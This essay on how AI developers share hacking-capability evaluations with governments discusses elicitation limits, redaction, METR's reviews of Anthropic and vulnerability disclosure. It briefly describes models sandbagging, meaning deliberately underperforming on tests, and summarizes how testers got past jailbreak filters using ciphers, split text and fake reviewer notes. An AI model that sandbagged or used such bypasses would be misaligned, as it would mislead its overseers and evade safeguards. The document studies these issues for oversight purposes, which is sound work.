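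The claim that a model cannot take over the router also covers untried attempts with better prompts, more computing power or further training. The 14% bound from 20 failures applies only to the setup the developer used. However many times the model fails with a poor scaffold, those failures don't show what it could do with a good one. To rely on the claim, an agency has to rule out other explanations for the failures.

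Some of those explanations are mundane, such as refusals and faulty use of tools. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both in a review of 6,390 records of models working on tests. A model that refused to attack the router, or couldn't get its tools to run, would score zero regardless of its hacking ability. The developer can tell the agency how many records it read and how many failures had such causes without sharing the records.

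Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is harder to rule out. UK AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when instructed to, but by late 2025 it had not found one doing so without instruction. Detection methods that worked on small models were less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task. An agency should give some weight to a developer's statement that it looked for sandbagging and found none, but less if the model is very capable.

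UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show that a negative result can quickly go out of date. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial site. The institute added that the model had got stuck in the office-computer part of the exercise, so the failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. By May, a newer version of the model had completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. An official who had read only that the model failed in April might have told power companies that they had more time.

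The newer version was probably better, but chance may have contributed to the difference. If the earlier version also had 10 attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as 26% despite its failures. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 60% for its true success rate. The ranges overlap, so the exercise alone does not show how much the model improved.

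Before an agency relaxes its defenses because a developer says a model lacks an ability, it should ask whether success had stopped rising as the testing budget grew, whether someone read the failed attempts, and whether the testers tried further training as well as better prompts. It should also ask whether the same setup brought out the ability in a stronger model, since a broken test would fail every model. The developer can answer each question in a sentence or two. The full elicitation method would be stronger evidence, but the developer may not want to share it even if it failed to bring out the ability in this model, because it might succeed with the next one.

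Governments don't always keep this distinction when they summarize results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises an authoritative picture of "what frontier AI systems can and cannot currently do", but the Trends Report itself acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do. An agency making a decision can therefore rely more on the report's high scores than on its low ones.

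### Planning from a published trend

UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that, before the Trends Report, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The report draws on tests of more than 30 models over two years. It withholds the details of high-risk tasks and aims to describe trends without ranking particular models or developers. A minister could use it to decide how quickly to strengthen the government's networks, but not to decide which company's model to keep off government computers.

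In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, while the best models in the Trends Report completed 50% on average. In 2025, UK AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute called eight months an upper bound, so progress could have been faster.

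UK AISI had listed no second edition of the Trends Report by November 2026, but it revised its hacking estimate in separate posts. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, using a stricter standard of 80% reliability, and in May it reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded even that trend. An official who planned with the earlier eight-month figure would expect the length of tasks to grow nearly threefold in a year, while the 4.7-month figure implies nearly sixfold growth.

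This later estimate also has weaknesses. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and testers have timed few people on them. The 4.7-month figure also came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found a trend about 60% steeper when it allowed 50 million. An agency can reasonably decide to review its plans every few months, but it would be unwise to schedule spending around the predicted date for a particular ability.

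A comparison between models can give an agency a rough deadline. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models on hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. If an agency learns that a closed model can take over a type of router, it might want its routers replaced or better protected within four months, before people can download a similarly capable model and avoid the closed model's access rules. The agency can set this deadline without knowing how the attack works. But the gap is an average over the institute's own tests, so an open model could catch up sooner on routers.

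### Combining scores from several testers

Outsiders can partly check an aggregate judgment by comparing it with scores from other testers. In June 2026, Epoch AI did this for Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It combined about 15 sets of hacking tests, most of them measures of exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

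The review also explains why informed people had disagreed about Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger version in April. Several tests were also so easy for both models that the results could not show which was better. A developer could prevent confusion over versions by naming the exact one it tested, which reveals nothing about attack methods.

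The evidence was much less clear for finding flaws. Among 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

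An agency could respond to the exploitation result by shortening its deadline for installing software patches, since attackers may now turn a known flaw into an attack sooner. It would have less reason to pay extra for Mythos Preview to search its own software, because a cheaper model with the same budget might do nearly as well. Finley reported that more than 100 security experts and company leaders wrote to the government that month, saying the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Epoch AI's figures fit that view better for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

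Epoch AI had neither the attack methods nor most of the test tasks, so its review is good evidence that outsiders can learn a lot from scores and effort figures. But the review relied on published figures, including results that developers had reported about their own models. The security company XBOW had published scores for six models on a private test, and Epoch AI could not confirm any further details. An agency that receives one developer's judgment about an unreleased model has nothing to combine it with unless it runs its own tests.

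### A claim that outsiders could not check

Senator Mark Warner told the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026, that Mythos had broken into almost all American classified systems within hours, a much starker judgment than Epoch AI's. Finley reported that Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The committee's page for the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research organizations. None came from the NSA or Anthropic, and the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment when the Associated Press asked about the tests.

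Warner's statement gives a success rate ("almost all") and a time ("hours"), but omits the details needed to interpret them: how many systems were tested, what counted as breaking in, whether the model started from inside the networks, and what tools and expert help it had. The anonymous official gave Finley an important qualification, that finding flaws within hours did not mean exploiting them, but outsiders could not check that account either.

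The claim became less accurate as it spread. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, The Economist quoted Warner correctly, and social media users then turned the quotation into news that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said the line should not be read literally and regretted not adding caveats. Joshi's view that the result "surely" depended on other tools and very particular conditions is an experienced journalist's sensible guess.

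Warner argued that the government should require tests of advanced models before release. The official's weaker account supports that argument nearly as well, since a model that finds flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours is worth testing before release. The account would be much less useful to the head of a classified network in an allied country. It might justify an urgent review, but it gives no basis for deciding which systems to examine first or whether the network's existing defenses would have stopped the model.

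The claim would have been unusually valuable if it had come with the test conditions. UK AISI had warned in April that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Classified American networks are presumably among the best defended, so the NSA's tests could have helped to answer that question. Other testers could not repeat those tests, and in June an American export directive also cut off UK AISI's access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow.

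The NSA could have released a fuller judgment without naming a system or describing a flaw. It could have reported how many systems it tested, how many the model found a flaw in, how many the model gained control of, whether the model started inside the network, and how many hours of expert help the model received. Releasing even these details carries some risk, because a foreign service that learned how many classified systems were vulnerable would have more reason to keep trying to break into them. The NSA could have shared the details privately with allied governments and congressional committees, but neither Warner's statement nor the press reports show whether it did.

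## Redacted reports and who sees the missing parts

A redacted report supplies most of what Warner's statement lacked, including how the testers set up the test and why any failures occurred. The agency can judge most of the test for itself, but it has to trust the developer about what was removed. It has more reason to do so if the developer explains each redaction and lets someone independent read the full report.

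### Redacting the router report

The developer starts by marking every passage that would help an attacker. It should mark phrases rather than whole pages, because facts that defenders need are often mixed in with the method. For example, a page of prompts might also record that ordinary requests failed, which suggests that a casual user wouldn't stumble on the attack.

The developer then replaces each marked passage with a description of the type of information removed and the reason for removing it. Here is part of an invented report on the router before redaction. Larch, Kestrel, Wren and Rowan are placeholders for technical details.

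> Plain requests failed during preparation. We then wrote Prompt Set C, which tells the model to begin with the Larch module and follow the Kestrel procedure. All 20 scored attempts used this set. In the 7 successes, the model found the Wren flaw in Larch and wrote a program that uses it to take control of the router. Nine of the 13 failed attempts ended because the model ran out of tokens. The program also worked on a Rowan router.

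The redacted version might read:

> Plain requests failed during preparation. We then wrote a set of prompts. [Removed: instructions that direct the model's search. Security: they would also work on other products.] All 20 scored attempts used this set. In the 7 successes, the model found a flaw and wrote a program that uses it to take control of the router. [Removed: location and type of the flaw. Security: no repair is available yet.] Nine of the 13 failures ended because the model ran out of tokens. The program also worked on a router from a second manufacturer. [Removed: the manufacturer's name. Security: no repair is available yet.]

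An agency can learn from the redacted version that the success rate would probably rise with a larger token budget and that replacing one brand of router with another might not help. It still can't find the flaw, and its network staff don't know what an attack would look like. The reasons given for each redaction also indicate how long it should last. The developer can restore the details of the flaw once both manufacturers have released a fix, but it has no such date for restoring the prompts.

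The size of a redacted gap can reveal what was removed. In 2004 the cryptographers David Naccache and Claire Whelan recovered the blacked-out word "Egyptian" from a published White House intelligence briefing by measuring the gap and testing which words would fit. Replacing the redacted text with a standard label such as "Removed" prevents this. The developer must also delete the words from the file, because drawing a black box over them can leave them underneath. In 2019 lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with blacked-out passages that reporters could read by copying and pasting them.

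The developer keeps an unaltered full copy so that someone can check the redacted one against it. Anyone who holds such material becomes a target. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, often handles developers' confidential information. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May it had caught attackers probing its systems and trying to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive. To limit what any one person could leak, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. METR (2026) explained in February that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename.

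An independent reader then compares the two copies, checking that each description is accurate, each reason holds up, and the conclusions still follow from what remains. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR found the redactions justified on balance. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also received the unredacted version of a later report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

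The comparison is less useful if the developer controls what the reader may publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. METR now puts a "redaction summary statement" near the top of such documents. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four AI companies, METR used this statement to assure readers that it had noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Sato, a METR staff member, needed only three lines to list what METR had removed from its published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato added that none of this had affected the conclusions.

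### A public summary of weaknesses in safeguards

A developer can go further and give the public only a list of the kinds of weakness that testers found, instead of a whole technical report. Anthropic did this in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and published none of the testers' prompts. CAISI and UK AISI had tested the filters that Anthropic uses to catch jailbreaks, and got past early versions by putting harmful requests into cipher, splitting harmful text into innocent-looking pieces, and adding false notes that a person had already reviewed the material.

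Anthropic was most specific about the false notes, a weakness it had already patched. It was vaguer about an automated system that the testers had recently used to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective one, a result it was still using to improve its safeguards. An engineer at another company could use the list of weaknesses to check that company's filters, and an attacker could use it for ideas about what to try. Neither could tell how serious the weaknesses were, because Anthropic left out the number of attempts, the hours of work and the success rates, even though those figures would not have helped an attacker much.

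### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough recent example of outside access combined with heavy redaction, though it is not about hacking. It estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

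Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

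Readers could still learn a lot. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see from these figures that the speed-up is probably real but that its exact size is uncertain. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Readers have much less evidence for judging that estimate and mostly have to trust METR.

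Anthropic allowed METR to publish the scores of unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument untenable. If Anthropic had redacted them, a careful reader might have reached a different conclusion from METR's and had no way of knowing why.

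Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes an even stronger case. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about it, so the missing pages might not settle the matter.

METR also disclosed several facts that bear on its own reliability. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

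On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report or a reason for each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), gave one general reason for the redactions, that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. It accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply the same day, under the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that reasons against publishing the material did not justify keeping it from a committee that would not publish it.

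Byrne has a point, since White explains in the letter the danger of rivals reading the material but not why the committee would pass it on to them. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. But Anthropic had already accepted that risk with METR, so the committee could fairly ask what precautions would satisfy the company.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain safety documents, including a report with each new model. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with other laws. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep that information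 for five years.

The router passage above would probably meet this standard. The law requires developers to describe their redactions, give reasons for them and keep a full copy, but it doesn't require an independent reviewer to compare the two versions. It also doesn't entitle the public or a security agency to see the full copy, though state investigators could seek it later. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that used redaction to reverse the meaning of a result would risk breaking the law. These rules cover documents that developers publish to comply with the law, so they would not govern METR's account of its own investigation.

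SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the reports to the federal government after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. A successful laboratory test on a router probably doesn't count as such an incident. But if someone used the model in a real attack that killed people, the office could send the developer's report to a federal agency without letting the developer choose who reads it.

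### The bird flu papers

Even when everyone agrees that some people should see the missing parts, choosing those people and getting the material to them can be hard. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made viruses based on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams sent their papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

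In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that could help someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, took the request seriously but wanted the government to write a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them.

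The government didn't produce a workable system for sharing the full papers only with people who needed them. Laboratories in countries where the virus was circulating wanted to know which mutations to look for, so the people with a good reason to read the full papers were scattered around the world. Someone would have had to hold the papers, decide who qualified and stop recipients from passing them on. American export controls and freedom-of-information law complicated any scheme. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and they favored publishing the papers in full after a delay.

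In March the advisory board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June. The board changed its position partly because there was no way to limit access, but also because the revised papers made clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and because officials had given the board new information about risks and benefits. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favor publication. It is therefore hard to say whether the board would have kept to its first recommendation if a good access system had existed.

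A developer with an exploit for a router has an easier problem, because it can name nearly everyone who needs the details, namely the manufacturers and a few defenders. The prompts are more like the bird flu methods, because every maker of network equipment, other AI developers, and testing institutes abroad have a legitimate use for a good way of finding flaws. A developer that wants to share the prompts selectively should agree on who can read them and under what rules before it announces the finding. In 2011, the argument over access to the bird flu methods began only after the journals had the papers and Fouchier had described the work at a conference.

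### Tearlines

American intelligence agencies routinely share their conclusions with people while hiding their methods from them. One way they do this is with a tearline, a portion of an intelligence report that gives the substance of a more secret report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. The name comes from a line where someone could tear off the part that was safe to pass on. The Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 209 in 2012 to set out how agencies should write and distribute tearlines.

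Suppose the NSA learns from a tapped phone that a foreign group plans to break into the computers of American ports. The full report identifies the phone, and if it reached too many people, the group might find out about the tap and stop using the phone. The tearline might read "A foreign group plans to attack port computers this month", so a port's security manager can call in extra staff without learning about the phone.

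When an agency asks a developer for its prompts, the developer can cite this practice. The agency expects port managers to act on a conclusion without seeing the method behind it, so it can hardly object in principle to receiving one itself. But the agency can reasonably reply that its own reports have safeguards. Other analysts with the right clearance can read the full report behind a tearline, its writers follow common rules for describing how reliable their sources are, and congressional committees can investigate if the report turns out to be wrong. A developer's redacted report has no comparable safeguards unless the developer arranges them. The port manager might also complain that the warning doesn't identify which computers to check, and an agency with a redacted router report would have the same complaint.

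### Redactions that hide weak evidence or trade secrets

The version of a report that reaches a wider audience can leave out doubts as well as methods. In October 2002 the American government published a paper on Iraq's weapons programs, based on a classified intelligence estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the public paper had left out caveats and some agencies' disagreements, which made it sound more certain than the classified estimate. The government could have kept words such as "probably" without revealing its sources.

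The risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 is a milder case. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because Anthropic used an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

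A developer can also leave evidence out without marking a gap, so a report with no redactions may look more open than it is. METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions but relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey that the company only summarized. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. It did assess the report's argument, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and wording (METR, 2026).

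The same could happen in the router case if a researcher gave the model a hint in five of the seven successful attempts and the sentence recording this also named the faulty module. The developer could remove the sentence in good faith for security, and the agency would then plan for a model that works alone when it mostly doesn't. To prevent this, the developer can remove only the module's name and keep the mention of the hint. More generally, if a passage would lower a reader's confidence in the result, the developer should always leave in a statement saying so. The independent reader can look for such passages first.

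Trade secrets are hard to separate from dangerous details. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish some safety information because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive. Both reasons apply to a scaffold that finds flaws in routers. A report that redacts the scaffold should label the gap with both, because they last for different periods and justify excluding different people. An agency that doesn't sell AI models poses little direct commercial threat, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the scaffold from it if it is bound by a confidentiality agreement. The chance that the agency will use the scaffold for its own attacks is a much better reason.

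Anthropic's defenders argue that some commercial secrets should also be kept for safety reasons. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. People who worry that AI is already advancing too quickly have reason to take this seriously. Byrne concluded instead that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. The safety argument is convenient for any company that wants to protect its lead, so an outsider who has seen the redacted material should judge case by case whether it holds.

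In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works with METR, gives three reasons. Rival companies mainly learn about each other's safety practices from public documents, outside scientists can't contribute without evidence, and nobody can tell a good evaluator from a friendly one if both publish only verdicts. Cotra is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, where much of the evidence doesn't include attack methods. Even so, METR did not publish its prompts or code in the investigation that Cotra offers as a good example. Publishing evidence about the quality of the test while withholding the prompts seems a sensible compromise for the router as well.

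Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's November assessment but accepted them as a condition of getting it at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the rest. If Anthropic had been unable to redact, it might have refused to let METR in, and the public would know less. But if a developer can remove whatever it likes and still advertise an independent review, it has little reason to remove less next time. METR had the right to announce that a missing passage mattered to the conclusion, and that right stops such a review from becoming an endorsement that nobody can question.

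### Gaps that several reports fill

Readers can sometimes fill a gap in one report with details from another. Readers of Anthropic's public risk report in August knew only that its estimate was below two. After METR published its comments on the private version, readers of both documents knew how close to two it was. Anthropic had the chance to redact those comments, so this disclosure was not accidental, but the same thing can happen unintentionally.

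Suppose there are 240 types of office router on the market, and three organizations each publish a careful notice about the finding. The developer writes that the model worked from built-in software that anyone can download, which is true of a quarter of the types. A government agency tells departments to check routers bought since 2021, which fits a fifth. The manufacturer, without mentioning AI, advises customers to turn off a feature that a tenth of the types have. The notices taken separately leave 60, 48 and 24 candidates. If the three properties are independent of one another, someone who reads all three notices is left with about one:

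240 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1.2

If each organization looked only at its own notice, all of them could pass the Canadian AI Safety Institute's check on what readers might infer. The calculation also favors the attacker because it leaves out the need to realize that the notices concern the same finding. Identical publication dates or a shared phrase would make that easier.

Redacting the same document differently for different recipients adds risk, because anyone who obtains two copies can compare them. Archivists at the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, have often compared versions of a government document released years apart and found that one contained what another had blacked out. A developer that sends differently redacted copies to CAISI, UK AISI and a router manufacturer takes the same risk if the copies leak or the recipients compare them. An agency may be able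 to get a partner agency's copy by asking for it.

The developer can reduce this risk by keeping one list of everything anyone has released about the finding and checking each new document against the whole list. It can make the same cuts in every copy for readers with the same level of access, and ask the manufacturer and the agencies to show it their notices before publishing them. These steps take time, which is a problem when a warning is urgent. An agency that wants to protect its networks today may reasonably publish first, even though this narrows an attacker's search.

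American agencies have long argued in court that they should withhold harmless-looking facts because an enemy could piece them together, and judges have often accepted this. The argument is sometimes right, but a developer could use it to justify removing almost anything, including the number of attempts and the reasons for failure. One safeguard is to make the developer explain to the independent reader which published facts would combine with the passage and what they would reveal. For the router, the developer could cite the agency's notice and the manufacturer's advice and show how few types remain. It would struggle to explain in the same way why nobody should know that 13 of the 20 attempts failed.

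## Which defensive tasks need full technical detail

An agency with only a redacted report on the router can't repair the flaw or recognize an attack, so it might reasonably ask for the exploit. But those two tasks require different parts of the finding, and the engineers who can repair the router usually work for its manufacturer.

### From the first warning to the tested repair

A warning has to include what is at risk, what to do and how soon to do it. "Move sensitive traffic off this type of router by Friday" is enough for a network manager to act on, and it contains no part of the exploit.

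The American government issued a warning like this about encryption on December 2, 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The NSA also urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agencies did not describe any attack, but operators could still follow the advice because the new standards already existed and the NSA listed older methods to remove. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

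People found it harder to tell how worried to be. The agencies wrote that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA wanted immediate action. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind most of the new standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet, but said these posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They didn't describe the attacks either, but they told operators that moving to the new standards would help.

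To rank threats, an agency needs to know how severe each flaw is and who could use it. Security staff often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns a few facts about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. If an attacker can reach the router over the internet, needs no password or unusual settings, doesn't have to trick anyone and gains full control, the flaw scores 9.8 in version 3.1. The developer can supply these facts, along with its success rate and costs, without describing the flaw itself. An attacker who saw these facts would learn that no password is needed, which narrows the search a little.

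Someone also has to confirm that the flaw is real, because manufacturers receive many false reports. That person needs the flaw's location and a demonstration that triggers it. The demonstration can be less dangerous than the exploit, such as a message that makes the router restart instead of giving the sender control. But a restart doesn't prove that an attacker could take control, and a skilled person could develop the demonstration into an exploit, so the developer should give it only to the manufacturer or a trusted coordinator.

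Checking a reported attack can take much longer without a working demonstration. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview developed. The attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, came with working code, so it was fairly easy to check. The attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, required far too much computation for anyone to carry out. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. A developer that withholds its demonstration may leave the manufacturer with a similarly slow check.

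To repair the router, the manufacturer's engineers need to know where the flaw is, what causes it and what input triggers it. The exploit saves them time, but they can often write a fix without it. An agency usually couldn't make the repair even with the exploit, because it doesn't have the router's source code and many routers install only software digitally signed by the manufacturer.

Network staff can use a detection rule to watch for attacks. The rule raises an alarm when it matches something in the network's traffic or logs. Staff don't need the exploit, but whoever writes the rule needs to understand the flaw or have a recording of an attack. Some rules reveal the flaw. If a login page lets in anyone with an overlong name, the obvious rule flags long names, and anyone who reads it can attack the page. A safer rule might look for what attackers do afterwards, such as creating a new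 administrator account, but it raises the alarm only once they are inside and misses attackers who do something else.

Checking the repair calls for the most detail. The manufacturer can run the demonstration again, but the fix may block only that version of the attack. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, studied 18 flaws that attackers used in the first half of 2022 before a fix existed. At least nine were variants of previously patched flaws. The manufacturer should therefore search for variants, and the developer's prompts and scaffold would be good for this. This is a strong defensive reason to use the method again, but not to give it to an agency, since the developer can itself run the search on the repaired software.

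| Task | Least detail needed | Who must hold it | Is the exploit needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Affected product, urgency and advice | Agency and network owners | No |
| Ranking threats | Severity score, success rate and cost | Agency | No |
| Confirming the flaw | Its location and a limited demonstration | Manufacturer or trusted coordinator | Only if the demonstration leaves doubt |
| Repairing it | Its location, cause and trigger | Manufacturer | Rarely, though it saves time |
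| Detecting its use | A detection rule | Network staff, with more detail for the rule's author | Not by the staff |
| Checking the repair | The demonstration and a search for variants | Manufacturer, with the AI developer's help | Often, by the manufacturer |

### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure gets this detail to the manufacturer before anyone else. The finder reports the flaw privately and sets a date for publishing it. The manufacturer confirms the flaw and prepares a patch, and the two sides try to announce both at the same time. If several manufacturers have the same flaw, or one doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator for help, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

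Disclosure deadlines exist because a manufacturer might otherwise leave a flaw unrepaired for years. Project Zero gives manufacturers 90 days to release a patch. If they do, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that customers can install the patch. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing which company and product a flaw affects within about a week of reporting it. These announcements give the public something like an aggregate judgment months before the details.

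AI makes it harder to choose a deadline for publishing software flaws. Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The article also cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that patches arrive an average of seven days after exploits. These facts favor shorter deadlines. But AI also finds so many flaws that volunteers who maintain free software struggle to keep up, and a shorter deadline could mean publishing flaws before the volunteers can fix them.

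Under coordinated disclosure, a security agency has no special claim to the exploit. Unless it owns affected routers or helps coordinate the repair, it can wait for the announcement. The NSA publicly supports coordinated disclosure and joined the agencies behind CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide for organizations that want outsiders to report flaws to them. The NSA's support for the guide doesn't show what it does with flaws that it could use for spying.

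Anthropic's attack on HAWK was an unusually easy case. HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to choose digital signature schemes that quantum computers can't break. It had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, working with a researcher who was not an expert in the field. The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

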